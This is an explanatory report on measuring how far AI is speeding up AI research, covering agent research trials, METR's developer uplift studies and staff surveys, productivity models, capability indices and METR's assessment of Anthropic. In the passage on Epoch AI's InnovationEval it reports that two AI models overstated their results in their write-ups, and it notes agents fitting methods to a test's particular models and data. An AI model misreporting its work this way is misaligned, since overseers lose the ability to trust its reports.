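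Some evidence also comes from outside Anthropic. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. They also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Predicting which of two ideas will work better and finding out why an experiment went wrong are different skills, and an agent working alone needs both.

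### Whole research projects

In a whole research project, an early bad decision can ruin everything that follows. Anthropic published a trial of a whole project in April 2026. It gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

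Methods for this problem are easy to score against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. A method's score is the share of the gap between them that it recovers when the strong model learns from the weak one. For example, if the floor is 60% accuracy and the ceiling is 80%, a method that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

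Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, or about $22 an hour. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other.

The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This may be because an agent that can try hundreds of variations against a score tends to find some that suit the particular models and data in the test. Human researchers do this too, but more slowly. The agents did more than follow instructions, since they came up with ideas that worked under the conditions they were given, but those ideas were less general than a reader might infer from the 97% figure.

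*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which measures whether an agent can invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the model has never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, though both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully match the human method, and they had already seen the technique, so their results are weak evidence that they can invent one.

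Epoch AI could measure the gain automatically, so a clear score evidently doesn't guarantee success. The 97% and the 15% are also less at odds than they look, because Anthropic compared its agents with what two people happened to achieve in a week, while Epoch AI compared its agents with a method good enough to publish. Most human research projects would do badly by Epoch AI's standard. Still, a company hoping to automate its research needs the successful ideas, and a single human method is a small sample for judging how often agents will find them.

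Other projects produce a written paper, which people then have to judge. The AI Scientist, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI and academic collaborators and described in *Nature* in 2026, generates ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, and one scored well enough to be accepted. Workshops have lower standards than the main conferences, and reviewers mostly judge what the paper says. The trial showed that the system could carry out the whole process from idea to plausible paper, but one success out of three at a workshop is weak evidence that it can find things specialists need to know.

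*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the AI reviewer it examined can't be trusted on its own. It also finds that reviewing the materials behind a paper, as well as the paper itself, reveals three kinds of failure.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published, so the models could not have read the answers. Those researchers then graded the agents' papers, a method the team calls shadow evaluation. The test comes from CRUX, a Princeton project whose members recorded their predictions before the runs, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. A second run, with a different model and different software around it, failed in the same ways.

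Authors who have spent months on a question may judge a rival answer harshly, especially one reached by a different method. They are also the most likely to notice when an experiment doesn't support its conclusion. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the study separates engineering from the rest of research more cleanly than any scored benchmark.

METR's new suite includes a similar test, in which models had to design evaluations that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated recent models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, whereas a year earlier models had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

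Epoch AI has also tested models on its staff's work, from graphic design to planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In an earlier exercise, in February, an Epoch researcher tried to hand his own job over to AI, and it failed every task. The two exercises used different tasks and grading, so they don't give a rate of improvement, and a plan that meets 65% of the requirements may still be too flawed to follow.

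Across all these trials, agents are strongest when they can check their own progress and weakest when they have to invent something or judge what is worth doing. Reinforcement learning is a likely cause, since it works best in fields such as code and mathematics, where a program can grade the answers. But it doesn't explain why agents at OpenAI, working without help, complete 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models, even though programming is supposed to be what they do best.

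### Whether research taste is a lasting barrier

Anthropic suspects that AI will learn research taste as it has learned other skills. It notes that models once couldn't explain a joke or solve a linguistic riddle and later learned to, and it sees the next-step results as an early sign that the same is happening with taste.

OpenAI's account of its own models offers some support. When it asked its pretraining researchers about GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, they attributed every core idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea had begun to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are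 a few people's recollections, and it is hard to say who had an idea that emerged from a conversation. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long, while others complained of low-quality output that they had to review closely before scaling anything up.

The case for a lasting barrier is that models learn from feedback, which is harder to get on research decisions than on code. A program can test code in seconds, but it may take a year to find out whether a line of research was the right one to pursue, and even then people may disagree. Testing an idea is also very expensive if its value only shows in a large training run. Anthropic acknowledges that the judgement separating a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more compute and data, and might require a new kind of model.

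A developer could turn its records of past experiments, including the failures, into questions with known answers, such as which of two changes improved the model. That would make some aspects of research taste as easy to grade as code. But the records cover only ideas that somebody thought worth trying, so a model trained on them might become an excellent judge of the kind of research the developer already does and learn little about ideas the developer has overlooked.

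Anthropic also argues that taste may matter less than people think. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, developers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. But Epoch AI's test suggests that incremental research also requires some invention. The method in that test was a modest improvement to training, the kind developers make between breakthroughs, and the best agent that hadn't seen the method achieved 15% of its gain.

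Agents with poor judgement about which ideas are promising might make up for it by trying far more ideas than people can. If small experiments that use little compute reliably identify the bad ideas, a developer could filter a thousand mediocre proposals and do as well as one inspired researcher. But if many ideas look good on small models and fail on large ones, someone still has to choose which few to test in a big training run, and a poor choice wastes compute that extra labour can't replace.

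## Estimating how much faster researchers work with AI

People still direct most AI research, so AI's effect on the pace of research depends largely on how much more it helps them get done. Researcher uplift is how many times as much a researcher gets done with AI as without it. With an uplift of 2, a researcher does in one week what would otherwise take two. Nobody can work the same week both with and without AI, so every estimate needs a substitute for the week that didn't happen. A randomised trial uses similar tasks that people did without AI, while in a survey, researchers imagine how the week would have gone. A third approach infers researchers' productivity from what they produced, such as code.

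### METR's 2025 trial

The first careful trial found that AI slowed people down. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 programmers who maintain large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

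Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, split up any that would take more than two hours, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, METR then flipped a simulated coin to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they had to work without generative AI. The developers recorded their screens, reported their hours and earned $150 an hour.

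METR defined the tasks before randomizing them because earlier field studies had counted lines of code or code changes, and AI can increase both without people getting more done.

The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Their uplift was therefore 0.84, while they believed it was 1.25. Outside experts did worse, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers' predictions of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, so their error was specific to the effect of AI.

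Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* addresses the obvious objections. The developers might have worked harder without AI to outdo it, but then the effect should have faded as the novelty wore off, and it didn't. Using AI too little when it was allowed, or secretly using it when it wasn't, could have hidden a speedup but not caused a slowdown. The developers left only 13 tasks unfinished, split about evenly between the two conditions.

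Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their code so well that they needed little help. The projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported having to make major changes to its code.

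Some of these conditions also apply at a frontier developer, where researchers know their own code well. But researchers there also write a lot of new code for short experiments, and according to the paper, AI might help considerably with small new projects. The tools have also improved greatly since the study, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about today's uplift. The gap between what people believed and what METR measured still matters because surveys depend on what people believe.

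### Why the follow-up trial failed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks for $50 an hour. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals ranged from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

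METR doesn't trust these figures, mainly because such a trial needs people who will let random assignment decide whether they can use AI. By late 2025 many developers would not, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks can make the trial greatly understate the speedup. If AI made half of a developer's tasks five times faster and did nothing for the others, and the developer submitted only the others, the trial would find no gain.

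The lower pay probably made this worse. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, and had trouble saying how long each had taken. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up by more than the raw data suggest, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method unreliable.

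*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save substantial time. The developer who gained most was 25% faster. The 12% estimate supports METR's suspicion, because developers tended to hold back the tasks they expected AI to speed up, but the reanalysis can't measure the speedup on tasks that nobody submitted.

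A trial could instead give everyone the same fixed tasks, or pay people more for a shorter and more intensive experiment. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have less room to choose tasks to suit the condition, but those who rely on AI would be even less willing to join, and METR would have more trouble detecting an effect. A frontier AI company running a trial would also slow its own research by having researchers work without AI, and the slowdown would grow with the uplift that the trial is meant to measure.

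### What researchers report

Surveys are cheap by comparison, and a company can run them on models it hasn't released. In August 2025, Anthropic's staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive as a result.

METR's more detailed survey, from spring 2026, covered 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, and measured speed and value separately. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value is how much more useful work a person delivers with it. The dashboard in the hypothetical week described earlier would have taken 24 hours to build by hand, so it would raise a researcher's speed but add almost no value. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to 2-fold gain in value.

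The range for value comes from three different questions. For one, respondents estimated how long they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. For another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, all without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them. METR had designed two of the three questions to give roughly equivalent answers, but the answers to those two were not roughly equivalent.

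There are other reasons to doubt the survey's estimates. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. The median respondent also recalled an uplift of 1.3 in March 2025, when the developers in METR's trial were working more slowly with AI. The respondents were a different group, but their recollection resembles those developers' mistaken belief that AI had sped them up.

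Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people across its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have been working on anyway, which should exclude most of the extra projects, such as dashboards, that they took on only because they had AI. Anthropic found the estimate plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

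Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the poll, what fourfold productivity meant or how far the company believed the figure, even though the poll was nearly the only direct public evidence of the speedup. Redwood still considers good surveys one of the best ways to measure uplift. METR (2026) raised similar problems with the model use survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR recommends asking about value, and surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work.

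By October, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model reported in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

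One could use the 2025 trial to correct the polls, but the result depends heavily on the method. The developers in the trial thought AI had cut their working time to 80% of what it would have been, but AI had actually raised it to 119%. Their true uplift was therefore about two-thirds of what they believed. If the same ratio holds at Anthropic, the fourfold gain becomes 2.7 and the twelvefold gain becomes 8. But the error might instead be a fixed 39 percentage points of working time. A fourfold gain means that work takes 25% of the time it used to, and adding 39 points gives 64%, or an uplift of 1.6. The same correction reduces the twelvefold gain to 2.1. A trial of 16 people with much older tools isn't enough to establish which correction is right, or whether either is. The polls are therefore better evidence that uplift has grown than of how large it is.

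### From faster tasks to faster research

Records of work avoid some of the problems with memory. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the analysis compared that with the time the staff spent. The estimated saving was about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. However, the estimate covers only tasks that people chose to do with Claude Code, presumably because they expected it to do them well.

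To get from faster tasks to faster research, one has to account for the rest of the work. Suppose a project used to take T hours, and AI makes a share s of it k times faster. That share now takes sT/k hours, and the rest still takes (1 − s)T. Dividing the old time by the new time cancels T and gives the general form of Amdahl's law, the limit described earlier:

uplift = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI makes half the work eight times faster, the uplift is 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8. If the tasks in METR's transcripts made up half of the staff's work, doing them 1.5 to 13 times faster would mean an overall uplift of 1.2 to 1.9.

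The law also helps check large claims. Even if AI does its part instantly, it has to speed up at least 75% of the work for an uplift of 4, and at least 92% for an uplift of 12. Before AI, a researcher with a true uplift of 12 must therefore have spent no more than 3 hours and 20 minutes of a 40-hour week on everything that AI doesn't speed up, including meetings, reading and deciding what to try.

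### When people can shift their effort

Amdahl's law can underestimate how much AI speeds up research because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. When AI makes one kind of work faster, researchers can do more of it in place of slower work. For example, a researcher who once spent two days thinking about which of five data filters to build can now have agents build and compare all five, replacing some of the thinking with extra code.

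Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. At σ = 0, people need the two inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The higher σ is, the more easily one replaces the other. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies this to coding and everything else that a researcher does. If coding took a share β of the researcher's time before AI, and AI makes each hour of coding g times as productive, the uplift with the best possible division of time is

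U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, where the exponent is undefined, the formula approaches U = g^β, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. For a researcher who spent half their time coding and now codes eight times faster, the uplift is 1.8 at σ = 0, 2.8 at σ = 1 and 4.5 at σ = 2. The uplift can depend as much on σ as on the speed of the tool, and nobody has measured σ for AI research.

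### Kwa's argument from code output

Kwa gets around this by starting from how much code people produce, instead of how fast they produce it. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day as they had before coding agents. That figure reflects both the speed of coding and the time that people chose to spend on it. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will have moved their time elsewhere, so coding must have become extremely fast for output to rise eightfold. If code is a good substitute, they will have moved their time into coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. The two effects largely cancel out, as Kwa's results for a researcher who used to spend half their time coding show:

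| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

This stability is partly luck, because σ has the least influence when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to the observed figure. An eightfold rise is impossible at σ = 0, because researchers who need code and other work in fixed proportions would have no use for more than twice as much code. So either code can replace some other work, or much of the new code isn't comparable to the old.

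AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. Adjusting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66, and Kwa settles on about 2.5 from coding agents alone. AI also helps with other work. If it made that work 1.3 times faster, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

The estimate depends considerably on how much time researchers used to spend coding. Kwa assumes half, which is roughly the median of what people suggested when asked. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the uplift from an eightfold rise exceeds 2 only if coding took more than a third of their time, since the cube root of 8 is 2. At 30%, the uplift would be about 1.9.

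The main objections concern the code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may write more lines to do the same job. This seems to have happened in METR's 2025 trial, where developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, according to a rough central estimate. If that applies to Anthropic, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Some of the code may also be barely useful. METR's staff, for example, have had AI build a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, which they wouldn't have made by hand. The model also assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way helps research most, but some may write more code because it's fun with AI.

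Kwa replies to the first objection that Anthropic's output per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times that old level in the next two quarters, so a switch from terse human code to wordy AI code can't explain much of the later rise. This reasonably answers the concern about wordiness, but not the concern about barely useful code, which people have more reason to write as coding takes less effort.

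Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's who helped run the 2025 trial, finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one number. Rush points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the amount of real code has risen only about 2.5-fold. In the Cobb-Douglas case with half the time spent coding, that gives an uplift of 1.6. An uplift above 2 requires real code to have risen more than fourfold, so the argument works only if at least half of the eightfold rise is genuine. Anthropic could check this fairly easily by having an AI strip unnecessary lines from samples of old and new code, then asking engineers how much they would miss the remaining code.

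### Why a company speeds up less than its researchers

Even if each person's uplift were measured correctly, it would not equal the acceleration of the whole company. Suppose five engineers each write ten code changes a week, and one reviewer can check 60. If AI lets each engineer write 20, each has an uplift of 2 in writing code, but the reviewer can still check only 60 of the 100 changes. The team's output rises by 20%, from 50 changes a week to 60.

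Data from outside the frontier AI companies suggest that this is common. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers got more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than output. Anthropic has a similar problem with ideas, because its staff and models now come up with far more projects than it can pursue.

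It also matters whether AI makes people faster or acts more like extra staff. Kwa calls the first "serial uplift", where everyone does everything several times faster, and the second "parallel uplift". Ten researchers can't finish ten steps in a tenth of the time if each step depends on the one before. Agents that work in parallel are closer to extra staff, so a researcher who correctly reports that replacing them and their agents would take four people may not finish a project four times as fast.

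Research needs compute as well as labour, and working faster doesn't give researchers more chips. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests a rule of thumb that, with fixed compute, the overall speedup is the serial uplift to the power of 0.55. Kwa's uplift of 2.83 would then give an overall speedup of 1.77, and a company would need an uplift of about 3.5 to double its pace. This would explain how Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI had sped up its overall progress by much less than a factor of two, even if its researchers were more than twice as productive.

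The polls are harder to reconcile with the company's progress. Under Greenblatt's rule, the fourfold gain that staff reported in March would have slightly more than doubled Anthropic's pace, and the twelvefold gain they reported in October would have made it almost four times as fast. According to the extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found the staff's reports "challenging to interpret" and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate. Either the staff overestimated their uplift or something besides compute is holding the company back, and probably both.

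## Measuring whether AI progress has sped up

Another approach is to measure the models that researchers produce. If a company's models improve faster than they used to, its research has accelerated, whatever its staff believe about their own productivity. Acceleration here means how many times faster AI capabilities improve now than in a stated earlier period. Estimating it requires a scale that works for both old and new models, and enough models to tell a lasting change of pace from one unusually good release. Even a clear acceleration could have causes other than AI, so attributing it to AI requires separate evidence.

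### How a capabilities index works

No single benchmark stays useful long enough to measure whether AI progress has sped up. Today's models all score close to 100% on the tests that distinguished 2023 models from one another, and the 2023 models would have scored close to zero on today's tests. A capabilities index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI.

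The index relies on item response theory, a statistical method that also lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Suppose a is 0.1 for two benchmarks with difficulties of 140 and 160. A model with a capability of 150 should score 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. If its successor scores 88% and 50%, both results put it at 160. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to link them.

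Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those numbers are arbitrary, but they don't affect estimates of acceleration, because moving the zero or changing the size of a point leaves the ratio of two slopes the same. Stretching the top of the scale relative to the bottom would change that ratio. A gain from 150 to 160 counts the same as a gain from 130 to 140 only because of the formula, so any claim that the rate of progress has doubled depends partly on the formula. Developers also train models with popular benchmarks in mind, and people write new benchmarks in response to what models can do. Either practice could bend or straighten the trend in scores without a matching change in the models' abilities.

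Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a technical summary, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and only a sparse overlap links it to Epoch AI's public data. Anthropic can therefore score unreleased models on tests that outsiders haven't seen. AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores.

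### Finding a change of pace

The usual way to look for an acceleration is to plot the best score at each date and fit two straight lines that meet at a break point. If the break comes at time t₀, then

before the break: C = c + b·t

after the break: C = c + b·t + d·(t − t₀)

The earlier slope is b, the later slope is b + d, and the acceleration is the ratio (b + d)/b. The method assumes that steady progress follows a straight line. Time horizons grow exponentially, so Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes their logarithm first.

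Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and mentions that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning. Agents were still too weak to do much research, so the pace of progress has nearly doubled before without AI causing it.

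The estimated speed-up can depend heavily on the choice of break point, as it does for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic calculated that with a break at Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the rise in its models' scores sped up from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast. With the break at Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it sped up from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, or 4.28 times as fast. The estimates differ because both of the later lines climb about 11 points by the time of Mythos Preview, but the line from Opus 4.5 starts about four and a half months earlier and the line from Opus 4.6 only two.

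The higher figure depends almost entirely on two models, and a line fits any two points perfectly. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend, but Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, scored only about 1 point above it. Opus 4.7 didn't affect the estimate because Anthropic's calculation used only models that beat the previous best. In April, a single jump explained the scores about as well as a faster pace did. Choosing the break after seeing the data lets an analyst pick the one with the most dramatic result, so it is safer to report results for several breaks, as Anthropic did, and wait for more models.

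### METR's assessment of Anthropic

More models became available over the summer, some only inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 to find out whether its progress had sped up and why. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. On November 5, METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

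In an account quoted by Mowshowitz, METR says it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers, and records of how efficiently Anthropic had trained its models over the years. It also saw figures for training compute, headcount, code output and spending on agents, staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and worked closely with the two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring acceleration. Anthropic withheld a small number of items that METR wanted.

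METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. So Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. METR also considered evidence it couldn't publish, and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

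The unreleased models make a considerable difference. The Indian Express reports that between July and October Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Mowshowitz points out that the internal scores are hard to reconcile with the argument that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged, though someone looking only at released models could still make that argument. Anthropic had published its own estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included the newer models.

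The scores could still reflect both a jump and a smaller change in slope. Adding a constant to the line after the break allows for this by letting the line start higher. Luisa Rodriguez reports on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Toby Ord did this, reasoning that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and got an acceleration of about 1.4. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and got 1.63, or 1.69 if the new slope began ten weeks later. dprkay also suspects that two of the internal models are alternative versions of released ones, which would mean the chart contains fewer independent results than it appears to. Too few models come after the break to distinguish a jump from a change in slope with much confidence, but all of these fits show some acceleration.

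METR's variations on the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, although Rodriguez says that almost every version came out at around 2. METR had reasons from the start to find a large acceleration surprising. It wrote that ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have to increase remarkably to make up for both. Most of the staff on the project still came to believe in the doubling, though some disagreement remained, according to a German translation of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

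METR also looked for bottlenecks that might soon stop the improvement, and saw no evidence of a major one in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

### Attributing the acceleration to AI

If the slope became steeper, something must have changed to cause it. Anthropic uses far more training compute than it did two years ago, but its compute was already growing then, and that growth helped produce the old slope. Compute can explain a lasting acceleration only if it began to grow faster. METR, which had the figures, was confident that it hadn't. That may not rule out a single unusually large training run, which could have produced a jump at Mythos.

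By the same reasoning, hiring more researchers will steepen the slope only if their number grows faster than before, or if the new ones are much better. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report brought up hiring. One considered it the most important factor, and the other ranked it in the top two. A single breakthrough or a new store of data should raise scores once, after which progress returns to its old rate. Rodriguez says that such events may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

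METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning, but some of the evidence is public. Several researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up their part of the work, and one explained that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Staff said that AI mainly assists people, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The timing also fits fairly well, since the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

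But the acceleration may have come too soon after agents improved for them to have caused all of it. Researchers take a while to learn to use a better agent, and their improvements then have to go through training before they can raise a score. An agent that became useful in October 2025 should have had most of its effect in 2026. METR acknowledges this, saying that other causes probably played a large part in the late-2025 acceleration. Anthropic had similarly interviewed the people responsible for Mythos Preview's gains, and it attributed those it could identify to human research done without significant help from the models of the time. So AI has probably kept up an acceleration that people started, and its 80% share applies to the pace in October 2026, not to the whole year before it.

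If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and AI's share of it is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. AI alone would therefore have raised Anthropic's pace of progress to about 1.7 times the old pace, and the other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times.

This assumes that the effects of the causes add. If they multiply, AI's factor is 1.9^0.8, which is also about 1.7. AI's factor depends much more on the total acceleration. It would be about 1.3 with Ord's total of 1.4, and 2.6 with a total of 3. The causes may also be impossible to separate cleanly. If Anthropic hired more people and gave each of them hundreds of agents, part of the gain came from having both.

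Another check is whether AI helps enough to have this effect. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress. In her model, progress comes from growing training compute and better software. If each supplied half of the old pace and compute keeps growing as before, software progress must become three times as fast for the total to double, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If software supplied two-thirds, it must become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are uncertain.

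If labour and experiment compute matter equally to software progress, the pace of progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling that pace takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times, because a faster pace also uses up the easy ideas faster.

That is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in polls. Without the adjustment for harder ideas, a gain that large would make software progress about 3.5 times as fast and overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. The polls therefore conflict less with METR's estimate than they seem to when one assumes that all of Anthropic's progress speeds up with its research. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the range is wide and Cotra had to guess how much labour and compute each matter.

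The most serious rival explanation is that Anthropic benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous blogger, breaks down the public ECI scores by company. The 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI, whose slope roughly doubled and then stayed constant. Anthropic's slope showed no such change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused OpenAI's acceleration, it could have caused Anthropic's too, and unlike an ordinary breakthrough, it could keep improving models for years as developers put more into it.

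This explanation accounts for both changes with one cause. OpenAI's researchers also use capable agents, yet by nostalgebraist's estimate OpenAI hasn't had a second acceleration, which METR's account would need to explain. However, METR saw Anthropic's records on reinforcement learning and on training compute in each area, which nostalgebraist couldn't. If the cause is reinforcement learning, Anthropic's slope should stay at about twice its old value, as OpenAI's did, but if the cause is AI that keeps getting better at research, the slope should keep getting steeper.

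### Google DeepMind's record

If AI's help can nearly double the pace of progress, other developers that rely on it should also be speeding up. But in October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, based on an internal capability index that had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

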